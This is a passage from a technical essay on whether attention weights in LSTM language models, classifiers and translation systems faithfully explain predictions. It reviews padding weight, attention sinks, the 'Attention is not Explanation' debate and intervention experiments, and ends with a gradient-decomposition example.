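$$\text{TF-IDF} = \text{occurrences in the document} \times \log\frac{\text{number of documents}}{\text{documents containing the word}}$$

The second factor depends only on the word, so the term $w_x^{\top}x_i$ could store something close to it. One could test this without a heatmap by computing $w_x^{\top}x$ for every word in the vocabulary and checking whether it rises with rarity. A preference for names, or for nouns in general, would also produce the streak, and one musician is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

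The phrase about summer is weaker evidence than it looks. When the model generated "reminder" and "of", the large weights fell on the words immediately before them, "nice" and "reminder", as the recency baseline would predict. Only the large weight for "summer" fell further back, on "reminder" instead of "of". If "of" has a low score, as a very common word might, then "reminder" would just keep its large weight for another step.

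The nostalgia explanation would require the weight on "reminder" to depend on what kind of word was expected next, which a query-free score does not allow. The model may well associate reminders with summer, but that association would have to be in the LSTM states or the output matrix $V$, neither of which the heatmap shows.

### Weight on empty places

Early in a text, most of the window is padding. After a start marker and two words, a window of eight still has five empty places, and a layer that weighted every place equally would give them 62.5 percent of the weight. The weights start out nearly even here too, so training has to reduce the padding's share from about that level. To bring it down to 10 percent in this example, a padding token's score would have to be 2.7 lower than a word's.

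Short training is therefore a reasonable explanation for the weight on padding. If the reviews were much longer than the window, only the first few predictions in each would have involved padding, so the model would have had few chances to learn to ignore it. Rhodes generated samples after every second pass through the data. If the weight on padding fell steadily across those samples, that would support her guess.

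But the model may also have had a use for the padding. If $P$ is the total weight on it, the context vector splits into two parts:

$$z = P\,\bar{u}_{\text{pad}} + (1-P)\,\bar{u}_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_{\text{pad}}$ and $\bar{u}_{\text{text}}$ are the weighted averages over the padding and over the text. The padding comes first and the LSTM always starts blank, so the vectors at the padded positions are the same for every review. They add a nearly constant term to the output, which could favor the words that usually open a review, and the weight on them scales down the text's contribution. With even weights, $P$ falls from 0.625 to 0.5 to 0.375 over the next two words. The context vector therefore indicates how far into the review the model is. A stored zero vector had a similar effect in Salton and Kelleher's averaging model.

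So a weight on padding can mark position. It affects the prediction, and removing it might well make the model worse, but it doesn't retrieve information from any word.

Padding receives weight only if the program doesn't mask it. The layer that thomwolf published accepts a mask, which is a list of the empty positions, and multiplies the exponentials at those positions by zero. The padding in Rhodes's heatmaps has visible weight, so her model must have run without a mask.

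### Attention sinks

Current models, which are transformers, show a related pattern at the start of a text, though the findings may not hold for LSTMs. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. When they let a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters keep only the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity rose above 5,000. Perplexity fell to 5.4 when the model also kept the first four tokens, and to 5.6 when they replaced those four with line breaks.

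The model therefore depended on having some tokens in the first positions, though their content hardly mattered. Part of the reason is that softmax makes the weights sum to one. If a sink that holds 80 percent of the weight is removed, every other weight becomes five times as large, and the head returns a vector of a size that the later layers never received in training.

The fixed sum of the weights also helps explain why sinks arise, since a head's weights must add up to the same total even when it has nothing to retrieve. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025), Gu, Pang and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that they trained with a sigmoid applied to each score and no fixed sum for the weights.

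Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, nearly all of the head's weight goes to the first token, a marker that opens the text. That marker has a very small value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5. A heatmap of these weights would highlight the smaller contribution. Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to the first token is useful because it keeps information from different positions from mixing too much over many layers.

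The padding in Rhodes's heatmaps probably could not have worked as a sink. A head can put its weight on a sink at some steps and retrieve information from earlier words at others only if its scores respond to the current state, and the textgenrnn layer has no query. A transformer head can also use a sink without losing the current token's information, because that token's vector bypasses the attention layer. In textgenrnn everything passes through the weighted sum, so putting all the weight on padding would leave the prediction with no information from the text.

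An LSTM with a state-dependent score and a direct path does meet both conditions. The weights that Daniluk and colleagues and Salton and colleagues reported in such models, mostly recent or nearly even, don't look like sinks, though neither group was checking for them. (The sentinel that Merity and colleagues added to their pointer model is a resting place by design, and it shows up in the weights as a separate entry.)

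### When translation weights miss the matching word

In translation, researchers can check the weights against a word alignment, which links each word of the translation to the source word it renders. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, cites evidence that attention matrices can differ widely from alignments, though it acknowledges the temptation to interpret them as alignments.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention weights of recurrent translation systems with word links from fast-align, a standard alignment program. They checked how often the source word with the largest weight was the one fast-align had linked to the output word. The two matched for 72 to 78 percent of output words in five of six translation directions, but for about 15 percent from German into English. In the example they print, the large weights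 fall one position away from the matching words throughout the sentence. The system still translated well, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

The neighboring position may have carried the information. The encoder in this kind of system reads the source sentence in both directions, so each stored vector also describes the words around it, as iconix (2018) explained in *Not Enough Attention*. Training rewards only the right translation, so the vector at the third position need not be the best source of information about the third word. If the encoder puts that information one position later and the attention layer learns the same shift, the translations are just as good.

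The system that translated in the opposite direction, from English into German, was in the group with high agreement. The architecture therefore allows such a shift but does not require it. Whether a model learns the shift may depend on the language pair or on chance, and repeated training runs would show which.

Koehn and Knowles also mention a less puzzling reason for some weight to fall on words other than the matching one. A model translating a verb may also attend to the verb's subject. This would help it choose among several translations of the verb, but an alignment doesn't record the relation between the two words.

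Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, looked for such relations. They trained two LSTM systems on 4.2 million German–English sentence pairs and compared the attention weights with handmade alignments for 508 sentences. In one system, the decoder (the LSTM that writes the translation) receives no information about earlier attention when it computes its state. The other system, called input-feeding, passes each step's output vector, which includes the retrieved context, to the next step.

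They used two measures. Attention loss measures how far the weights are from the human links, and entropy measures how widely they spread:

$$L(y_t) = -\sum_i A_{t,i}\,\log \alpha_{t,i}, \qquad E(y_t) = -\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,\log \alpha_{t,i}$$

$A_{t,i}$ splits a total of 1 equally among the source words linked to the target word $y_t$. If there is only one such word, the loss is the negative logarithm of its attention weight. The table also gives the alignment error rate, which uses only the source word with the largest weight, and BLEU, a standard score for translation quality (higher is better). GIZA++ is a program built only to align words.

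| | Without input-feeding | With input-feeding | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on the 508 sentences | 23.85 | 27.18 | |
| Alignment error rate | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | |

Weights that depart from the human alignment are not always mistaken, even though the better translator has weights closer to that alignment. Ghader and Monz split the input-feeding system's results by part of speech and found that attention loss was lowest for nouns and almost twice as high for verbs. Verbs also had a higher entropy, meaning that their weights were more spread out, although people had linked them to hardly more source words than nouns (1.2 on average against 1.1). Yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns.

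That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nouns include more rare words and are harder to predict wherever the weights fall. The correlations within each part of speech are more informative. Predictions of nouns tended to be worse when attention loss was high, but for verbs the correlation was low, so the model did about as well on verbs when the weights fell on words other than the matching one.

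Ghader and Monz infer that translating a verb requires attention to other parts of the sentence, but the low correlation shows only that attending to those parts does little harm. The correlation would also be low if the decoder's state already made the verb likely, so that the weights hardly mattered at that step. Their account does fit otherwise puzzling results from other groups, who had trained attention to match alignments. In one case, this training helped a great deal with online shopping text, which is full of unfamiliar product names, but hardly at all with other text.

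The direction of the stray weight could help to show whether it retrieves information about the matching verb from neighboring words. The encoders of Ghader and Monz process the German sentence only from left to right, so a verb's neighbors can contain information about it only if they come after it. Weight to the right of the matching verb might therefore retrieve information about the verb, but weight to its left must retrieve something else, if it retrieves anything.

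For pronouns and particles, the weights were also spread out and were only weakly related to the quality of the prediction. Ghader and Monz think the model may be unable to determine where to attend in these cases.

### Relation, side effect or noise

An unexpected weight may reflect a real relation that the reader hadn't thought of. It may also be a side effect of the architecture, like the padding and the sinks, or noise that another training run would not reproduce. All three look like a dark square in an odd place on a single heatmap, but researchers can tell them apart by changing the model or the text.

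| Change | Real relation | Side effect | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from other random values | Returns | Returns | Moves or disappears |
| Put an unrelated word in the same place | Disappears | Stays | No regular change |
| Move the word elsewhere in the sentence | Follows the word | Stays with the place | No regular change |
| Remove the suspected cause in the architecture | Mostly stays | Disappears | No regular change |

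Xiao and colleagues' line breaks are an example of the second test, and Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models are an example of the fourth. Applying the fourth test to Rhodes's padding would mean retraining the model with a mask. If its predictions at the start of a review got worse, the padding had been supplying something, most likely the position.

The musician's name needs a finer version of the second test. One could replace "goddard" with an equally rare word that isn't a name, and then with a common name. The layer would be responding to rarity if the streak survived only the first replacement, and to names if it survived only the second. Either pattern would be worth knowing about, but it would concern "goddard" alone, not its relation to "released" or "now".

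The German–English shift doesn't fit neatly into any column. It is completely regular within one trained system, so it isn't noise in the usual sense, but it might disappear in the next training run. The third test would also mislead, because the weight would move with the matching word, always one place away from it. An experimenter who changed only the word under the dark square would conclude that its content didn't matter much and might call the weight a side effect. Changing the neighboring word as well would show where the information came from.

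## Does changing the weights change the prediction?

To test directly whether a prediction depended on its attention weights, one can overwrite the weights, keep the text and the rest of the model the same, and recompute the prediction. In 2019, several groups did this with recurrent text classifiers and found that the prediction often hardly changed. The same changes ruined the output of translation systems. None of these groups tested a recurrent language model, which has similarities to both classifiers and translation systems.

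A text classifier gives one label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. For a single text and two labels, the classifiers in this dispute have roughly this form:

$$e_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(e), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta^{\top}\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

The hidden states $h_i$ come from an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and $\hat{y}$ is the probability of one of the labels. The score is query-free. There is no direct path, so everything that reaches the output passes through the weighted sum, and one would expect the weights to matter a great deal.

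### Different weights, same verdict

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both properties on seven two-way classification tasks (film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects, hospital records), four sets of questions about a text, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

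For the first property they used two measures of importance. One was deletion, meaning how much the output changes when a word is removed. The other was the gradient, which describes how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's $\tau$:

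$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The table gives averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the average differed between labels. In the last column, a simple layer that handles each word separately replaces the LSTM.

| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
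|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This agreement is weak. The last column suggests that the weakness comes more from the recurrent layer, which mixes the words before attention weighs them, than from attention itself.

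Most pairs of words in a long review contain two unimportant words, and which one ranks higher is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also lower the agreement between the gradient and deletion measures, yet on nearly every task those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention. They concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words. This is a large concession because people reading a heatmap mostly look at its darkest squares.

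To test the second property, they shuffled each text's weights among its positions 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts with one dominant weight, the output hardly changed. In a negative film review containing "what a waste of time", the largest weight was on "waste", and the model gave the review a 1 percent probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.6 percentage points.

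"Attention is not Explanation" also reports a search for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the model's output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In a negative film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 1 percent. On many texts, the difference between the old and new weights was close to the maximum possible on the paper's measure.

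For positive cases of diabetes, however, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and alternatives were hard to find in the search. Jain and Wallace suppose that a few words in such a record reveal the diagnosis, so the classifier fails when it doesn't attend to them.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether a weight shows the importance of the stored vector it multiplies, which is a weaker claim than that it shows the importance of a word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and left the hidden states unchanged. For example, if the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first changes the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

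Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some applied attention directly to words. Others, called hierarchical, combined the words of each sentence into one vector and then applied a second attention layer to the sentences. The table gives Serrano and Smith's figures for how often removing a single sentence's weight changed the decision of a hierarchical model with recurrent layers.

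| Change in decision, percent of texts | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when removing the largest weight | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only when removing a random other weight | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| In both cases | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| In neither case | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

Removing the largest weight had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences. The sentence with the largest weight may still have contributed to the decision. A question about sports, for example, may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which would be enough, so removing one would not change the decision.

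Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If a ranking correctly puts the most important weights first, removing a few from the top should be enough to change the decision. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of weight and gradient.

Removing the largest attention weights first usually changed the model's decision sooner than removing weights in random order, but it often took far more removals than ranking them by gradient. In ten of the sixteen models with a recurrent or convolutional layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In several of the models, the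 decision on a typical text changed only after nearly all the weights were removed, so no ranking explained much. In models with neither kind of layer, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

However, the gradient has an advantage because it has a sign. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the decision. For example, if the model has called a review negative, removing a heavily weighted "great" would strengthen that decision. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, using models that included LSTMs. Removing the word with the largest weight made the predicted label more probable for 31 percent of Yelp reviews. Multiplying the weight by its gradient reduced that to 2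 percent. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that large weights might mark what matters for any label, not just the predicted one, and their test doesn't measure that.

However, in 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing the item the gradient ranked first. The gradient's advantage came from texts where several items had to be removed to change the decision. So, at least in these classifiers, the darkest square in a heatmap is more trustworthy than the order of the other squares.

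### An explanation or the explanation

The best-known reply to Jain and Wallace is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). They accept that attention weights agree only weakly with gradient and deletion measures, but their objections concern the alternative weights.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights without changing the parameters that compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the attention layer and the rest of the classifier were trained together, and that no trained model produced the weights that fell on "was". Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so their results don't show that one set of parameters could produce all of them. A fair test would use a complete model that assigns different weights across the texts but makes the same predictions.

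They add that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. Attention weights offer an explanation of a prediction and need not be the only one. In a two-way classifier, alternatives are bound to exist. The output depends on a single number:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \theta^{\top} h_i$$

An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. To leave the prediction unchanged, a new set of weights has to meet only two conditions: it must sum to 1 and produce the same output as the original set. The weights can therefore still vary in 177 independent directions, as long as none becomes negative, so it is not very surprising that a very different set can give the same prediction.

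This argument weakens the adversarial search much more than the shuffling. A random shuffle isn't designed to preserve the output, so when the output stays the same anyway, the classifier's output doesn't depend on which positions get the large weights. It doesn't matter that no trained model would have produced the shuffled weights, because testing whether one part of a machine affects the result requires changing that part and holding the others fixed.

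Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed their own tests, the first of which was to train the classifier with the attention weights fixed and equal. If it does as well as before, the learned weights are not much use as an explanation, or in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from the rest of the study, which also removes some of the evidence Jain and Wallace had relied on.

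The second test used eight copies of each model, trained from different random starting values. The copies had similar weights on the short reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For records without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, so it is not much of an achievement for an adversary to move them far from the original.

The third test checked whether the weights would be useful to a model with no recurrence. This model processes each word independently of its neighbors, then combines the results using weights supplied from outside the model. The table gives F1 scores.

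| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

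The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights must therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, so they are not arbitrary for these datasets.

The adversary in the last row is the complete opposing model that Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for. They trained it to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights away, with $\lambda$ setting how much the second aim counts:

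$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second measures how far apart their weights are. With suitable values of $\lambda$, the adversary's predictions differed from the original model's by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, although its attention weights were far from the original model's. So a developer can train a model to show misleading weights while its predictions stay nearly the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who hopes for one true explanation. They also point out that the adversary could not move the weights as far as the text-by-text search did without also changing the predictions.

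They conclude that the adversary's weights are not a serious alternative to the original ones, because those weights worked poorly as a guide. The comparison is a little unfair for diabetes, where the guiding weights came from an adversary that was trained with a large $\lambda$ and itself scored only 0.690. On film reviews, however, the adversary scored 0.905 as a classifier, and its weights were still poor guides.

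That result has another possible explanation. A bidirectional LSTM can store its prediction for the whole review in the hidden state at "was". An attention layer that puts its weight there retrieves that prediction, but a simple model given only the word "was" gets no useful information. The adversary's weights may therefore show quite accurately which hidden states it used. The simple model tests whether the weights point to useful words, which matters to anyone reading a heatmap, but it doesn't test whether the LSTM based its prediction on those words.

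Both sides can therefore be right. An LSTM classifier's attention weights often mark useful words, but its output often doesn't depend on those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter later wrote in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) that how well attention works as an explanation depends on the task and dataset. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that neither side has definitive theoretical support, since both rely mainly on experiments.

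### One text, two texts and translation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the dispute had focused on an unusual kind of task. They compared models that classify single texts with models that relate two texts and with recurrent translation systems. For each, they tried equal weights during both training and testing, equal weights during testing only, and shuffled weights during testing. The first four rows of the table show accuracy in percent, and the last two show BLEU, a score for translation quality.

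| Task | Learned weights | Equal, training and testing | Equal, testing only | Shuffled, testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Review ratings (Yelp) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Simple questions (bAbI) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Translating image captions | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Translating news commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

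The second and third columns of scores show whether the task requires attention and whether a trained classifier depends on its weights. A Yelp classifier that has equal weights from the start loses only half a point, so the task hardly requires attention. Equalizing the weights of a classifier that has already learned to use attention lowers its score by 6.3 points, so that classifier did depend on its weights to some extent.

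Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by showing that query-free attention over a single text has the same form as a gate. It multiplies each stored vector by a number that depends only on that vector, apart from the shared softmax denominator. They conclude that such weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The mathematical point is correct but doesn't establish this conclusion, which has to rest on the experiments. A gate that blocks some words and admits others could still be a good explanation of the prediction.

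They also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. With the original weights, people judged the words relevant for 84 percent of film reviews and 98.5 percent of simple questions. After shuffling, the top three words were relevant for only 12 percent of the reviews, but 84 percent of the predictions were still correct, down from 91 percent. For the questions, correct predictions fell from 98 to 24 percent. The original weights for the film reviews looked sensible to people, but the predictions mostly didn't depend on them.

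The collapse on sentence pairs shows that the weights carried necessary information, but not that they were a good explanation. In that model, the final classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only by setting the weights. Equal weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, and the model scores 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give. It would fail without that sentence whether or not the original weights were a good explanation.

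Translation has a similar bottleneck. The decoder gets its information about individual source words through attention, so equal weights give it the same average of the source sentence at every step. A decoder trained with equal weights still reaches 20.9 on image captions, probably because captions are short and predictable.

### From classifiers to next words

A language model's recurrent state has a direct path to the prediction, which makes it easier for the attention weights not to matter. The classifiers had no such path, and changing their weights still often had little effect. A language model is therefore unlikely to depend more on its weights than a classifier that receives everything through them. The collapse in translation doesn't carry over to language models, because a language model with equal weights still has its recurrent state.

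Salton and Kelleher in effect already ran Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test on language models, as did Miculicich Werlen and colleagues. Both groups found that a plain average predicted about as well as learned weights. By the standard of that test, the learned weights add little to these models' predictions, so there is little for a heatmap to explain.

A language model's larger output, by contrast, makes it harder to change the weights without changing the prediction. A two-way classifier produces one number, while a language model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so many more conditions have to hold for the prediction to stay the same. Suppose a sentence has thirty stored vectors of 300 numbers each. Unless one of them is an exact combination of the others, every set of weights gives a different context vector, so there are no free directions like the 177 in the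 film review. (A memory of word embeddings is an exception when a word occurs twice, because both places hold the same value and weight can move between them without any effect.) Different context vectors may still lead to very similar predictions, but an adversary would find it much harder to search for weights that produce them.

Vashishth and colleagues' gate argument applies directly to a language model with a query-free score, such as one version of Salton and colleagues' model, but not to one with a state-dependent score. The other version of Salton and colleagues' model has a state-dependent score, but its weights stayed nearly equal anyway.

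In models that copy words, such as the pointer model of Merity and colleagues, the attention weights are the probabilities of copying each word, so moving weight from one word to another changes the prediction by definition.

To test this for ordinary attention, someone would have to shuffle the attention weights of a trained LSTM language model, keep the hidden states fixed, and measure how much the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith warn that counting changed decisions would not work well here, because with thousands of possible next words almost anything can change which one ranks first. In the German example of Tran and colleagues, *ab* was only a little more probable than *und*, so a small shift could reverse their order without meaning much. The change in the log probability of the actual next word would be a better measure. It would also help to report results separately for predictions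 with one dominant weight, since shuffling nearly equal weights does almost nothing, whatever the model relies on.

### Redirecting attention in transformers

The dispute has since moved to transformers, where Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", the part of the attention weights that affects the output, and report that it has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. If only part of the weights has this role, a heatmap of the full weights can still mislead.

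A more recent experiment changed the weights of models that predict the next token. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a clause. They added a constant $\delta$ to the scores of these tokens in every layer and head:

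$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i(e_{t,i} + B_i), \qquad B_i = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{for articles, prepositions and punctuation}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The models were GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the versions of LLaMA 3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. All are transformers and small by current standards. With $\delta = 2$, attention to the chosen tokens, measured five tokens back, rose by 16 percent in OPT and 24 percent in the smaller LLaMA.

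Changing the attention weights brought no lasting benefit. Dangal and Shakya report no significant effect in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA. OPT gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, which roughly cancel out. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without determining it.

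I would be cautious about that conclusion if the experiment stood alone, because its measurements are hard to interpret.

The paper reports the effects in percentage points of "degradation", but the only such percentage it defines is the decline of attention weights with distance, so it is unclear how far the experiment measured predictions. The rise in attention, 16 to 24 percent, is also strangely small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single head a token's weight would rise this little only if the chosen tokens already held about 80 percent of the total. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they did not check whether attention rose at the longer distances where they report no benefit.

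Dangal and Shakya support their conclusion with a retrieval test, in which a model had to prefer the right invented name over three others from the same text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5 percent. Average attention had fallen by 82 percent at that distance in OPT and by 90 percent in LLaMA, so the model that kept more attention on distant tokens also retrieved better, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though their attention was much weaker at 80. This is evidence against attention as a predictor of retrieval, but it is uncertain because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

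Inserting commas at clause boundaries hurt predictions less than inserting random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens help through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive. But in a transformer, the contents of one position can reach another only through attention, so the weights on the commas must matter. The experiment suggests at most that raising the weights on commas in all heads at once doesn't help. Changing particular heads can have an effect. When Timkey and Linzen forced four heads of GPT-2 to attend to the wrong noun, its predictions shifted part of the way.

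If changing a recurrent language model's attention weights does not affect its prediction, the model may not be using the attended word, or it may be getting the same information through its recurrent state.

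## Why can a word with a small weight have a large influence?

An earlier word can affect a prediction by four routes, and its own attention weight controls only one of them. In an LSTM, the other three can easily have more influence. A separate cause is that the stored states in many trained LSTMs resemble one another, so the prediction depends little on which of them gets the weight.

### Four routes to the output

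In the plain attention model, the current state is $h_t$, the memory holds the earlier states, and the context vector is $z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} h_i$. Let $y$ be the log probability of some particular next word, and $x_j$ the embedding of the word at position $j$. By the chain rule, a small change in $x_j$ changes $y$ by a sum of four terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dy}{dx_j} ={}& b^{\top}\alpha_{t,j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dx_j} && \text{its own stored state}\\
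&+ b^{\top}\sum_{j<i<t}\alpha_{t,i}\,\frac{dh_i}{dx_j} && \text{later stored states}\\
&+ b^{\top}\sum_{i<t}\alpha_{t,i}\,(h_i - z_t)\,\frac{de_{t,i}}{dx_j} && \text{the weights themselves}\\
&+ a^{\top}\frac{dh_t}{dx_j} && \text{the direct path}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $b$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the context vector, and $a$ is its gradient with respect to the current state, each with the other held fixed.

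A heatmap shows $\alpha_{t,j}$ for word $j$. The first line is the only one where this is the sole attention weight, and even there it is multiplied by how strongly the state at $j$ responds to its own word and by how strongly the output responds to the context vector. The line for later stored states contains other words' weights, because those states still hold some information about word $j$.

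The line for the weights themselves comes from softmax, where raising one score takes weight from all the other positions:

$$d\alpha_{t,i} = \alpha_{t,i}\Big(de_{t,i} - \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,de_{t,k}\Big)$$

A word with a small weight can have a large influence by changing which states the model retrieves. With a query-free score, the word can change only its own score and those of later positions, but with a state-dependent score it also helps form the query and so can change the scores of all positions. In the sentence-pair classifier that Vashishth and colleagues tested, the whole second sentence influenced the output only by changing which states the model retrieved.

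*Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar sum for networks that feed the attention output back into the recurrence. In these networks, a word's information can pass through attention, return to the state and pass through attention again. The number of terms in the sum doubles with every step, reaching 1,024 after ten steps, so no single row of weights could summarize a word's influence.

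Kerg and colleagues conclude that a state whose weights are all near zero contributes nothing to what the model learns. But their formula includes a recurrent term with no attention weight, so their conclusion can hold only over stretches long enough for the recurrent signal to fade.

Their experiments show that the benefit of attention depends on the task. They trained networks to reproduce ten characters after a delay of 100 steps, then tested longer delays. At 2,000 steps, a plain LSTM had an accuracy of 19 percent, and an LSTM with attention over selected states had 99 percent. The recurrent state had lost the characters, so the information must have come through attention. When the task was to predict the next character of the Penn Treebank, both models scored 1.36 bits per character.

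### A worked example

Suppose each state is a single number that keeps 80 percent of the previous one and adds the new word:

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The first four states are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= x_1\\
h_2 &= 0.8x_1 + x_2\\
h_3 &= 0.64x_1 + 0.8x_2 + x_3\\
h_4 &= 0.512x_1 + 0.64x_2 + 0.8x_3 + x_4
\end{aligned}
$$

The model is at the fourth word and gives the first three states fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. (Fixing the weights removes the route through the weights themselves.) The context value is

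$$z_4 = 0.1h_1 + 0.2h_2 + 0.7h_3 = 0.708x_1 + 0.76x_2 + 0.70x_3$$

The weights differ sevenfold, but the three contributions are nearly equal, and the word with the largest weight contributes the least. Most of the first word's contribution, 0.608 of the 0.708, comes from the states at the second and third words. If the output is $z_4 + h_4$, the direct path adds the following:

| Word | Weight | Own stored state | Later stored states | Direct path | Total |
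|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
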